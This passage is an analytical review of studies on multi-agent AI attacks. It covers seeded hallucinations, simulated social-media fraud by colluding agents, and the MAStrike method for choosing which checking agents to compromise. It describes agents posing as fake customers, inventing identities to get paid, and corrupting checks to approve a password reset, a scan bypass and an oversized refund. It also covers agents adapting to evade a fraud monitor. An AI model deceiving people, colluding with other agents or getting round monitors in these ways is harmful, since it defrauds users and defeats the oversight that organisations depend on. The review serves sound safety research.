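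The researchers also tested a compromised agent that took no harmful action itself and could only try to persuade others to act. It failed with every model in every kind of team. Tao and colleagues' attackers could also only use persuasion, yet they often succeeded. There were two of them instead of one, but the difference in goals probably mattered too. Persuading agents that a wrong answer is right may be much easier than persuading them to do something that looks harmful.

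### One attacker that did more damage than two

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied how hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported claims) spread when agents read one another's answers. Jamshidi found that one compromised agent did more damage than two.

Six agents discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In the "seeded" attack, one compromised agent introduced false claims in the first round. In the "coordinated" attack, two compromised agents made false claims that supported each other. Jamshidi measured how many answers were correct and what share of all claims were hallucinations.

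| Result without a defence | One seeded agent | Two coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|
| False claims introduced by the attack | 2,720 | 2,185 |
| Correct answers, overall comparison | 78.1% | 90.3% |
| Correct answers, comparison of attacks | 78.6% | 81.7% |
| Hallucinated claims, comparison of attacks | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| Growth in hallucinations from first to last round, as stated | 1.28 times | 1.12 times |
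| The same growth, calculated from the rates for each round | 1.78 times | 1.58 times |

The study has serious inconsistencies. It gives two very different accuracies for the coordinated attack, and its stated growth in hallucinations does not match its figures for each round. The description of the experiment lists DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B as two of the three models, but most of the results by model are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Jamshidi reports 31,608 responses in total from 100 runs of each configuration, but six agents answering 1,317 questions over five rounds would produce 39,510 responses in a single run.

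The exact numbers are therefore unreliable. The two attacks rank in the same order on every measure in the table, but even if that ranking is correct, it doesn't show that coordination makes attackers less effective, because the lone attacker also introduced more false claims. It introduced about 24 per cent more than the pair did together, and about two and a half times as many as each member of the pair.

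In a third attack, Jamshidi corrupted the verifier, which checks the agents' claims, so that it accepted false ones. This attack involved the most false claims and did the most damage, which makes the effect of volume clearer.

| Attack | False claims introduced | Hallucinated claims | Percentage points per 1,000 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinated agents | 2,185 | 9.4% | 4.3 |
| One seeded agent | 2,720 | 12.8% | 4.7 |
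| Corrupted verifier | 3,140 | 14.5% | 4.6 |

The damage per false claim is nearly the same for all three attacks. Jamshidi's separate test of attack intensity is consistent with this. The hallucination rate was 1.8 per cent when the attacker introduced no false claims, 10.6 per cent when the share of false claims was 10 per cent, and 17.6 per cent when it was 20 per cent.

The hallucination rates of 9.4 per cent in the coordinated attack and 12.8 per cent in the seeded one may also include the attackers' own claims, which by Jamshidi's count made up 8.3 and 10.4 per cent of all claims. If they do, honest agents were responsible for only about 1 and 2 percentage points. Most of the measured damage would then be the attackers' own claims, not other agents' repetition of them.

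Jamshidi's proposed defence gives less weight to agents that have made many false claims, checks claims against outside evidence, and disconnects an agent when more than 20 per cent of its claims are false. It reduced the hallucination rate from 12.8 to 8.1 per cent in the seeded attack and from 9.4 to 6.3 per cent in the coordinated one. Unlike GroupGuard, it does not try to identify colluding agents. An attacker could therefore avoid disconnection by dividing its false claims among several agents, so that each stays below the limit.

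This possible benefit of coordination would not show up in a comparison where the lone attacker makes more false claims than the pair. A fairer experiment would have a lone attacker and a coordinated pair make the same total number of false claims, and add a second pair that makes the same number without a joint plan.

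## Fraud by groups of agents on a simulated social platform

A group of fraudsters on social media can do things that are hard for one fraudster, such as posing as several satisfied customers to praise an offer. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this cooperation helps them. The researchers placed ten malicious agents among 100 ordinary users on a simulated platform, then repeated the simulation with the same number of attackers but no private coordination between them.

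The study appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Its benchmark, or standard set of test scenarios, is called MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench.

### From a public post to a payment

The platform resembles Twitter. Users can post, comment, like, repost and follow one another, and a recommendation system favours posts that are recent, match a user's interests or come from accounts with many followers. Users can also send private messages, transfer money, click on links and hand over personal information. Each user has an age, a personality and a bank balance. In most experiments, Qwen-2.5-32B simulates all 100 honest users.

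The benchmark covers 28 types of fraud in seven categories: investments, products and services, jobs, prizes and grants, invented debts, charity, and personal relationships. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the fraudulent posts, and the researchers kept 100 for each type. A run starts with 140 of these 2,800 posts, divided among the malicious agents.

Ren and colleagues model fraud in three stages. A public post attracts a victim, a private conversation builds trust, and a request for payment follows. In one successful case, a user asked about a paid skills assessment. The malicious agent answered several questions about it, then requested a "refundable" deposit of $49.99. In a failed case, the agent asked for a $30 fee while the user was still trying to find out what the job involved, and the user broke off contact.

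### How the group shares work and lessons

Ren and colleagues told the malicious agents in their instructions that they belonged to a fraud group and how many partners they had, but let the agents choose their own tactics. The researchers call the resulting cooperation spontaneous, which is true of the tactics, but they had already formed the group and given it the means to cooperate.

Agents can message their partners, recognise their partners' posts and see how much attention the group's posts receive. They also write "reflections", up to five short lessons from their recent successes and failures, and read each other's.

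In one example with DeepSeek-R1, an agent advertised a dating coach but attracted no interest. It asked a partner to promote the advertisement and offered to promote the partner's next scam in return. The partner then commented on the advertisement, posing as a delighted former client. As in the false consensus attack on agent discussions, all the apparent support came from the attackers. Other agents posed as relatives or officials.

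A lone agent could post the same advertisement again, but it couldn't pose as an independent client under its own name. It would also learn more slowly. If only one of ten approaches works, ten agents that each try a different one and share their results will find it in one round, while a lone agent may need ten.

One person with ten accounts could carry out the same attack and get the same benefits, because all ten agents run on the same model, pursue the same goal and share their notes. The researchers call this collusion, but it could equally be a Sybil attack.

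### Success per conversation and harm to the population

The study uses two measures of damage:

- Success per conversation is the number of private conversations between a malicious agent and an honest user that lead to fraud, divided by the number of all such conversations.
- Population harm is the number of honest users who have been defrauded, divided by the number of all honest users.

These measures can rank attackers differently. Suppose three fraud groups each operate among 100 honest users.

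| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users contacted | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Private conversations | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Successful conversations | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Users defrauded | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Success per conversation | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Population harm | 8% | 24% | 12% |

Group A is the most persuasive, but Group B defrauds three times as many people because it reaches more of them. Group C has two members contact each user, and each of its 12 victims pays both members. Its population harm is half that of Group B, although Groups B and C steal the same amount if all payments are equal.

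Neither measure includes the size of the payments, so a user who loses $30 counts as much as one who loses $3,000.

### Results with coordination on and off

Ren and colleagues let the malicious agents privately share information and coordinate their strategies in some runs but not in others, and compared the results. The malicious agents ran on DeepSeek-R1.

| | Without collusion | With collusion |
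|---|---|---|
| Success per conversation | 35.0% | 60.2% |
| Population harm | 17.0% | 41.0% |

Collusion multiplied success per conversation by 1.7 and the number of victims by 2.4. The paper gives no margins of error, but its results for another model, DeepSeek-V3, give a rough idea of how much runs vary. With ten malicious agents and 100 users, the paper reports that model's population harm as 11, 12 and 15 per cent in different places. A gap of 24 percentage points is much larger than that variation.

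The result is good evidence that coordination helped these particular agents. But the researchers ran the comparison only with DeepSeek-R1, which was by far the most damaging of the models tested. A model that coordinates badly might gain little or nothing.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of the cooperation mattered. The agents may have gained mainly from fake endorsements, from sharing lessons or from telling one another which users to approach. The researchers could separate these effects by letting agents read each other's reflections without exchanging messages, and then letting them exchange messages without reading the reflections. They also didn't test a single fraudster acting alone.

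### Why one model did so much more damage

The table shows the results for all the models in the main comparison, with collusion allowed.

| Malicious model | Population harm | Success per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B) | 2–4% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B, 32B and 72B) | 2–4% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 3% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 21.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6% | 19.2% |
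| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 10% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no extended thinking | 17% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |

The Llama and Qwen 2.5 agents defrauded a few users without a single successful conversation. These users may have paid in direct response to a public post, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

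Ren and colleagues conclude that more capable models commit more fraud. The weakest models did little harm, which fits this conclusion, but the pattern does not hold among the strongest. Population harm ranged from 5 to 41 per cent among the four models with the highest scores for general ability (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1).

DeepSeek-R1's agents did more harm than DeepSeek-V3's mainly because they contacted more people. They privately contacted 75 of the 100 users, compared with 16 for DeepSeek-V3. If these counts come from the same runs as the main results, DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 55 per cent of the users it contacted and DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 69 per cent.

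The counts also suggest that many of DeepSeek-R1's victims paid more than once. Of the users its agents contacted, 34 heard from one agent, 22 from two, 7 from three and 12 from four or more, which makes at least 147 conversations. At a success rate of 60.2 per cent, at least 88 of those conversations succeeded, but there were only 41 victims. The average victim would then have paid more than two members of the group, as in Group C above. Population harm understates the damage from repeat payments because it counts each victim once.

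Almost none of the models refused to take part. Llama 3.1 405B often took no action. Among the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at 0.3 per cent.

Newer models vary more in how often they take part in fraud. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) asked ten models to play a seller who offers free garden furniture and collects a delivery fee in advance. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the role but agreed to be paid on delivery, which protects the buyer. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, and buyers paid in advance in 61 per cent of the 1,200 conversations.

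### Long conversations, busy accounts and larger crowds

Success per conversation was higher when the researchers counted longer exchanges.

| Rounds of conversation | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| 20 | 37.3% | 45.9% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 45.9% |
| 40 | 60.2% | 76.5% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that long conversations make users less cautious. However, the figures for 40 rounds are identical to the main results, so the table probably shows the share of frauds that had succeeded by each point in the conversation. That share cannot fall as the conversation continues, even if users become more careful. Testing the explanation would require the chance of payment in each round among users who were still talking and had not yet paid.

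Activity mattered too, and comments mattered more than posts. A new comment makes an old post count as recent, so the recommendation system shows it again. DeepSeek-R1's agents wrote 396 posts and 1,548 comments, while GPT-4o's wrote 204 posts and 193 comments. Qwen 2.5 72B's agents wrote the most posts of the three, at 534, but only 113 comments, and defrauded 2 per cent of users.

Most of this activity involved no visible teamwork. Other members of the group commented on only 15 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's posts and 9 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's.

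The researchers also varied the number of honest users facing ten DeepSeek-V3 agents.

| Honest users | Population harm | Number of victims | Success per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0% | 12 | 45.8% |
| 200 | 7.5% | 15 | 45.2% |
| 500 | 1.4% | 7 | 20.6% |

The paper concludes that a lower proportion of fraudsters reduces harm. But when the number of users increased from 100 to 200, the number of victims rose from 12 to 15, even though the share of users defrauded fell.

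Ten malicious agents defrauded 18 of 100 users in 100 steps. When the researchers increased both numbers tenfold, 100 malicious agents defrauded 165 of 1,000 users in the same number of steps. That is 1.65 victims per attacker, compared with 1.8 in the smaller group, so the larger group was no more effective per member. It was also slower, defrauding 7.4 per cent of users in the first 50 steps, compared with 13 per cent for the smaller group.

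### How the groups failed to cooperate

Ren and colleagues used a language model to check samples of the malicious agents' behaviour for 11 kinds of failure. The table shows the three most common, and two that concern cooperation more directly.

| Failure | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating completed steps | 9% | 19% | 52% | 70% | 87% |
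| Not noticing when to stop | 3% | 6% | 15% | 30% | 43% |
| Drifting away from the task | 15% | 42% | 24% | 30% | 61% |
| Withholding information from partners | 9% | 3% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Ignoring a partner's input | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The common failures are ones that an agent could also commit alone. Agents rarely ignored their partners, and DeepSeek-R1, the most successful model at fraud, withheld information most often. DeepSeek-R1's groups may therefore have done well more because their members were individually competent than because they worked together unusually well. The samples are small, with 20 to 33 cases per model, so the 9 per cent for withholding information represents three cases.

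### Warnings, bans and alert users

The researchers tested countermeasures on posts and messages, on individual accounts and on the whole community. These are the results against DeepSeek-V3.

| Countermeasure | Population harm | Success per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and private chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| Banning suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| Asking all honest users to share warnings | 2% | 12.5% |

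Halfway through a run, the platform added warnings to every fraudulent post and to private chats with malicious agents. Fewer users lost money, but the fraudsters succeeded in a slightly larger share of their conversations. Ren and colleagues call this a dangerous sign that the fraudsters adapted to the warnings.

A simpler explanation is that the warnings mostly prevented conversations in which the fraud would have failed anyway. DeepSeek-V3's agents had about 24 private conversations, and the fraud succeeded in 11. If the warnings prevented four conversations, only one of which would have succeeded, the success rate would rise from 11 in 24 to 10 in 20, or 50 per cent, without any change in the fraudsters' behaviour. The totals may also understate the warnings' effect, since some users had probably paid before the warnings appeared.

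A monitoring agent read each account's public posts and comments and banned the accounts it judged fraudulent. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, this reduced population harm from 10 to 2 per cent, whereas warnings reduced it only to 8 per cent. The monitor caught about 75 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's malicious agents. It missed one that mixed appeals for money with many harmless posts about art and charity.

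A group can learn from a member's ban. In a separate test, the remaining agents saw what each banned partner had posted and changed their behaviour. The share the monitor detected fell from about 90 to 75 per cent.

The monitor banned no honest users in ten runs, but that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, even if the runs count as 1,000 separate honest users. On a platform with a million honest users and 1,000 fraudsters, the monitor could then ban 3,000 honest people along with 750 fraudsters.

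Under the community measure, honest users received instructions to post warnings, tell others and share advice when they detected or suffered fraud. The measure worked almost as well when only half of them received these instructions. The warnings may have protected other users, but the instructions could also have made the users who received them more suspicious. A run with the same instructions but no way to pass on warnings would separate these effects. Some honest agents also blocked, reported and warned about fraudsters without being asked.

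### What simulated victims can tell us about people

The losses in these experiments depend heavily on which model plays the victims. When Ren and colleagues replaced Qwen 2.5 32B with the larger Qwen 2.5 72B in that role, DeepSeek-V3's population harm fell from 11 to 4 per cent. It fell to 1 per cent when DeepSeek-V3 played the users as well. Human users are not equivalent to any of these models, so these percentages are not estimates of how many people would lose money.

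A few lines of instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In Squire's experiment, three types of buyer paid in 87 to 92 per cent of the conversations in which the seller cooperated. A fourth type, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found, paid in 21 per cent. Some sellers persuaded this type of buyer by inventing an identity. Kimi K3 gave them a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and was paid in all 16. Squire warns against comparing any of these rates with those for real people.

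*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), another study of simulated scams, notes that real victims have emotions, can act outside the chat, and differ in age, financial literacy and familiarity with technology. A person might phone a relative before paying, or be lonely enough to ignore the relative's advice.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from people. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a human and an AI agent, without being told that one partner was an AI. Both partners then asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent and the human 18 per cent. This suggests that an AI can win enough trust to influence people, but the volunteers risked no money and each AI worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would lose or whether collusion would increase the losses.

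The same researchers' interviews with 145 insiders from romance-scam operations support the idea that fraudsters divide their work. About 87 per cent of the workforce handled the early conversations, and senior specialists took over to extract large sums. In the simulation, by contrast, agents mainly promoted each other's posts and approached the same users.

Simulations are better suited to comparing conditions than to predicting losses, because the attackers face the same artificial victims each time. But the effect of collusion could also depend on the victims, and the researchers measured it only with users simulated by Qwen 2.5 32B, which was deceived most often of the three models they tried in that role. Fake endorsements might work better on real people, who often rely on reviews, or less well if people have learned to distrust such endorsements.

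The results apply more directly to AI agents that spend money on people's behalf, since these agents could be the victims. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents on reconstructed scam sites. The agents were more willing to make payments than to give away passwords or wallet details. Some noticed suspicious conditions but paid anyway, sometimes because they took their user's instructions as permission to accept any terms the site imposed.

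## Choosing which agents to compromise in the MAStrike study

The fraudsters on the simulated platform could approach any user. An attacker inside a company's system has fewer options, because several agents check each request before another agent carries it out. If the attacker can compromise only two of these agents, a red team needs to know which two would do the most damage. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and the most damaging pair may not be obvious from the agents' job titles.

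In *MASTRIKE*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a formula from game theory to score each agent and choose a small coalition to compromise. A language model then writes a joint attack for that coalition. They tested the method, MAStrike, on their own benchmark, MABench.

### Two corrupted checks on a password reset

One of MABench's systems handles customer accounts at a simulated bank. A main orchestrator passes each request to two groups of checking agents. One group verifies the customer's identity, transactions and recent activity, and the other looks at the device, the account's history and the bank's policies. If the orchestrator then approves the request, a third group carries it out.

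In one attack, somebody asked the system to reset a customer's password to a value the attacker had chosen. The request came from an unfamiliar device and an unusual internet address. The attacker had compromised the agents that check identity and devices, and both reported no problems. The agent that reviews recent activity had not been compromised and flagged the risk, but the orchestrator went ahead with the reset.

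In the threat model, the attacker knows every agent's role and which agents talk to each other, and can read their messages, but cannot access the models' inner workings. The attacker can compromise at most k agents, by planting instructions or by tampering with their tools or surroundings, but cannot compromise the agent that holds the target tool, such as the password reset. An attack succeeds if the system uses that tool for the malicious purpose, so the compromised agents must cause this through what they report to others.

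### What each agent contributes

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s, divides a group's gains among its members. If the attacker compromises the agents one at a time in a random order, an agent's Shapley value is the average rise in the attack success rate when the attacker compromises that agent.

Let v(C) be the success rate when the attacker has compromised coalition C, and let n be the number of agents the attacker could compromise. The Shapley value of agent i is

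φᵢ = Σ w(C) × (v(C with i) − v(C)), where w(C) = |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain i, and |C| is the number of agents in C. The weight w(C) is the probability that exactly the agents in C come before i in a random order.

Suppose there are two agents, and an attack succeeds 0 per cent of the time when neither is compromised, 10 per cent when only one is, and 60 per cent when both are. The first agent compromised adds 0.1 to the success rate, and the second adds 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders, so each agent's value is (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3. The two values add up to 0.6, the success rate when both are compromised.

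The Shapley value doesn't show whether the agents need each other. For that, Xu and colleagues use the pairwise interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens set out in 1999:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ u(C) × (v(C with i and j) − v(C with i) − v(C with j) + v(C)), where u(C) = |C|! (n − |C| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

The sum runs over the coalitions that contain neither i nor j. With only two agents, the index is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.4, which is how much the pair's success rate exceeds the sum of the agents' individual success rates.

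The table shows four cases in which both agents have the same Shapley value.

| | Success with either agent | Success with both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can succeed alone | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The example above | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The effects add up | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| One is enough | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The first and last rows illustrate a rule of thumb in *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024). The index should be close to the value of the whole group when the members succeed only together, and close to the negative of that value when each can succeed alone.

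### Synergy without a joint plan

A positive interaction shows that two compromised agents complement each other, but not that they coordinated. If a door has two locks, picking both opens it and picking only one does nothing, so the interaction is at its maximum even if the two lock-pickers never spoke. In the password attack, one agent removed the objection about identity and the other removed the one about the device. Two attackers working separately, each wanting the reset approved, might have had the same effect.

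A negative interaction is just as easy to misread, because it can arise without any conflict between the agents. Xu and colleagues report that some agents with high Shapley values interact weakly or negatively, and suggest that such pairs may behave inconsistently. But success rates cannot exceed 100 per cent. If two agents each succeed 60 per cent of the time alone, their interaction can be at most 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, even if they always succeed together. If their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 84 per cent of the time, giving an interaction of −0.36.

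A researcher could separate the effect of a joint plan from that of capturing two complementary checks by compromising the same two agents twice. The first time, one author would write both sets of instructions together, and the second time, two authors with the same goal would write them separately. The MAStrike study does not make this comparison.

### From scores to an attack

To estimate the scores, the researchers replaced the outputs of chosen agents with harmful reports that looked harmless, left the other agents alone, and recorded how often the attack succeeded. For a new malicious task, MAStrike averages the scores from earlier tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar instructions. It then picks the coalition of k agents with the highest total of Shapley values and pairwise interactions.

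This total is not a predicted success rate. In the two-agent example, the total is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0, although the pair succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The Shapley values already include the benefit of acting together, so the rule counts that benefit twice.

Counting it twice can lead the rule to choose the wrong pair. Suppose there are four agents. A and B each add 30 percentage points to the success rate whatever the others do. C and D together add 40 points if the attacker compromises both, and nothing otherwise.

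| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | Interaction | Selection score | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| C and D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% |

The rule picks C and D, the less damaging pair. In the bank's system, the researchers had tested every possible coalition, so they could have chosen the pair with the best record on similar tasks. They don't compare their rule with this simpler method, or with attacking a random pair in the same way.

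Once MAStrike has chosen a coalition, a red-teaming agent writes manipulations for all its members together, so that their reports agree. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the red-teaming agent works out which check blocked it and revises the attack. The experiment on computing costs allowed up to three attempts.

Refinement seems to have helped very little in the bank's system. The reported rates for Claude Opus 4.7 correspond to 152 successes in 200 tasks, or 76 per cent. If every success came on the first attempt and every failure used all three, the average would be 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 3 = 1.48 runs per task, which is exactly the average Xu and colleagues report. If both figures come from the same runs, almost no attacks succeeded on the second or third attempt.

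### MABench and its three domains

Besides the bank, MABench simulates a software company and a sales department that manages customer relations. All three systems have the same layers: a main orchestrator, group coordinators and specialists. The tools resemble commercial products but act on invented data, which the researchers reset after each run.

The software company has technical reviewers and managers who must approve a change before other agents make it. In one successful attack, somebody asked the system to stop two security scans from blocking an urgent release. Two honest agents pointed out missing safety checks or approvals, and a third noticed that the request didn't match its stated scope. The attacker had compromised the security engineer and the change manager. Neither of them objected, and the release went ahead.

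In the sales department, a customer who had paid $153,600 received a refund of $192,000. One compromised agent reported that the customer was eligible for the larger sum, another approved it as within policy, and an honest agent issued the refund.

The benchmark lists 26 kinds of malicious request in ten risk categories, from freezing somebody's bank card to exporting customers' personal data. It also includes legitimate tasks to check whether each system works at all.

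### Success rates with two compromised agents

Xu and colleagues compared MAStrike with four earlier methods, adapted to the new systems. The first uses hand-written malicious prompt additions from TAMAS, a benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues. The second, GCA, uses joint-attack templates from Tao and colleagues' GroupGuard study. The third, AutoTransform, has a language model rewrite an agent's profile, and the fourth, AiTM, revises its attack after each failure. The table shows the average success rates across the ten risk categories when two agents were compromised.

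| Method | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAStrike | 61.8% | 55.6% | 51.0% |
| TAMAS | 0.0% | 2.3% | 15.3% |
| GCA | 0.0% | 2.8% | 14.0% |
| AutoTransform | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.4% |
| AiTM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers developed the MAStrike attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other two models, so these figures don't show that Claude Opus 4.7 is the least secure of the three. More than half of the attacks still worked on GPT-5.5, which suggests that they exploit the arrangement of roles as well as the quirks of one model. AiTM's attacks were also developed against Claude Opus 4.7, where none succeeded, so its scores of zero on the other models are weak evidence of how it would do if it targeted them directly.

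MAStrike's advantage is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. It differs from the earlier methods in how it chooses agents, how it tailors the instructions to their roles, how many channels it can use and whether it writes the attacks together. Any of these could account for much of the gap. The earlier methods' templates were also written for other settings. GroupGuard's attackers, for example, only had to lead a team to a wrong answer, whereas MABench requires a forbidden action.

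With Claude Opus 4.7, MAStrike's average varied widely by domain, from 76 per cent in finance and 75 per cent in software engineering to 29 per cent in customer relations. The low figure for customer relations may reflect the system's inability to carry out tasks more than good security, since it completed none of its legitimate tasks involving deals and only 5 per cent of those involving payments.

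The fraudulent payments succeeded more often, at 35 per cent. Scoring may explain some of this difference, since a legitimate task could require two actions, such as a refund and a confirmation, while an attack needed only a call to the target tool. Compromised agents may also have helped the attacks succeed by vouching for requests that honest agents would have questioned.

### More compromised agents, and checks that nobody heeds

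With Claude Opus 4.7, MAStrike's success rate rose steadily as the researchers allowed it to compromise more agents. The earlier methods gained little and sometimes did worse. Xu and colleagues explain that uncoordinated agents may send conflicting messages, which the others notice. This is plausible, but MAStrike's better results with more compromised agents don't by themselves show that coordination improved, because each compromised checker also leaves one fewer honest checker to object.

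Only a few agents had much effect on attack success, and most had Shapley values near zero. Which agents mattered depended on the task. The agent that retrieves transactions was critical in attacks on payments but mattered little in other attacks.

A value near zero should worry a defender. It means corrupting the agent makes almost no difference, perhaps because the system ignores the agent's objections even when the agent is honest. In the password case, for example, the activity reviewer gave a correct warning that changed nothing. A company might therefore believe it has ten independent checks when its safety depends on only two of them.

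One remedy is to let each checker veto a request. The password attack would then have required at least three compromised agents. But if honest agents raise false alarms, their vetoes will block legitimate requests. If six checkers each wrongly and independently object to 5 per cent of legitimate requests, the system will block about 26 per cent of them (1 − 0.95⁶).

### What existing guardrails missed

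Salesforce, which had researchers on the study, supplied several of its guardrails for a test on the customer-relations attacks. The team combined them into a detector that read complete records of the agents' messages, tool use and decisions, covering more than 1,000 conversational turns from three attack scenarios.

The guardrails had trouble because each step could look reasonable on its own. In the refund case, a report of eligibility followed by an approval and a payment looks much like ordinary business. Making the guardrails more sensitive would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate work. Some guardrails were twice as accurate against some coalitions as against others, and their accuracy differed by 15 per cent between risk categories.

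Xu and colleagues don't give the underlying detection rates, so "twice as accurate" could mean 40 per cent instead of 20, or 90 instead of 45. They also don't report the share of legitimate records that the guardrails flagged. The detector read each record only after the run had ended, so the test doesn't show whether it could have stopped an attack in time. With only three scenarios, the test shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

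### Does a real system need two compromised agents to fail?

By design, every attack in MABench has to get past several independent checks. A high success rate for pairs of compromised agents shows that these checks can fail together, but it doesn't show how many systems have such checks, or how often a single compromised agent would be enough in systems without them.

The rules also exclude some of the most useful targets. Attackers cannot compromise the agent with the target tool, and the six agents they can compromise in the bank appear to be the six checking specialists, not the orchestrators. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller hierarchy in which three agents analyse a request and a fourth writes the answer. They replaced one agent at a time with a version of the model that lacked safety training. Harmful answers increased most when they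 replaced the agent that writes the answer, whose role is closer to an orchestrator's than to a specialist's.

The multi-agent system in the MAStrike study was less safe than a single model even before any agents were compromised. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate was 59.1 per cent against the model alone and 86.7 per cent against a hierarchy of four copies of it. The requests were for harmful text rather than actions such as refunds, but the increase occurred without collusion.

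An attacker can also mislead a multi-agent system by planting a document. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested two widely used coding products, Claude Code and Codex, on a store of documents that contained one forgery. In Codex, the orchestrator, GPT-5.6 Sol, delegated the reading to the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The system accepted 44 of 180 false facts, compared with 58 for Terra alone and none for Sol alone. The attacker didn't need to compromise Sol as well, because Sol relied on Terra's reading.

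*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) compared collusion with other failures in a simulated financial system with seven specialists and a fixed rule that rejects a request if a required specialist vetoes it. Other failures outranked collusion on success rate, impact and "amplification" (the harm across the whole system divided by the harm at the point of attack). Corrupting information that the agents shared had the highest success rate, attacks that were delayed or persisted in memory had the greatest impact, and a single compromised specialist produced the greatest amplification.

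The amplification result is a weaker guide to total damage than it seems, because amplification is total harm divided by direct harm. Suppose one compromised agent does 1 unit of harm directly and 3 in total, while two colluding agents do 2 directly and 5 in total. The pair does more damage, but its amplification is 2.5 instead of 3. The finding about shared information is more relevant to MAStrike. If all the checkers read the same corrupted record, an attacker can mislead several at once without controlling any of them.

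### What the attacker needs to know and control

An outsider would rarely have as much information as MAStrike's attacker, but could infer some of it. *Illusion* (2026), which proposes a defence, considers attackers who know nothing about the agents' roles or connections but have obtained their messages and try to work out the connections from them. Obtaining the messages would still require a serious breach in most companies.

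The scoring stage requires access to the system as well as knowledge of it. The researchers tried 64 coalitions per domain and had four types of task, with 20 examples of each. Running every combination would take 5,120 runs per domain, or about 26 for each of the 200 attacks on the bank. The researchers could also overwrite the agents' outputs at will during these runs. A company can do all this when testing its own system, but a criminal would probably need a close copy of the target.

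The success rates also apply only once the attacker has compromised both agents. If each attempt to hijack an agent worked 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the whole attack would succeed in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.618, or about 2.5 per cent of cases. An attack through one agent would do equally well if it succeeded only 12.4 per cent of the time after the hijacking. Unless one method can capture both agents, adding the second would therefore have to raise the success rate fivefold just to match an attack through one.

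In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's importance depends on how researchers intervene, for example by removing it, changing its model or improving its instructions. MAStrike's scores come from replacing an agent's output completely, but its attacks may work through planted instructions or altered tools, so the scores may not show which agents are the best targets. An agent could be very damaging once its output is replaced, yet hard to manipulate with instructions.

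Lu and colleagues also describe earlier uses of Shapley values for language-model agents, which weakens Xu and colleagues' claim to have made the first such analysis. Using these values to choose targets for a joint attack is a more specific contribution.

### How reliable are the scores?

Testing each agent alone would take much less computation than estimating Shapley values. Lu and colleagues found that changing one agent at a time usually ranked agents much as Shapley values did, with between a half and a twelfth of the computation. The rankings agreed less when agents duplicated each other's work. Testing agents alone is poorly suited to MABench, where a single compromised agent is supposed to achieve little. If every agent scores zero alone, only tests of larger coalitions can show which ones matter.

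But those tests are noisy. With 20 tasks per coalition, the example with success rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.6 would give a Shapley value of 0.3 with a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.14, and an interaction of 0.4 with a margin of about ±0.28. These margins assume that the results for different coalitions are independent. Using the same tasks for every coalition should narrow them, as should averaging over more coalitions. Xu and colleagues report no margins of error.

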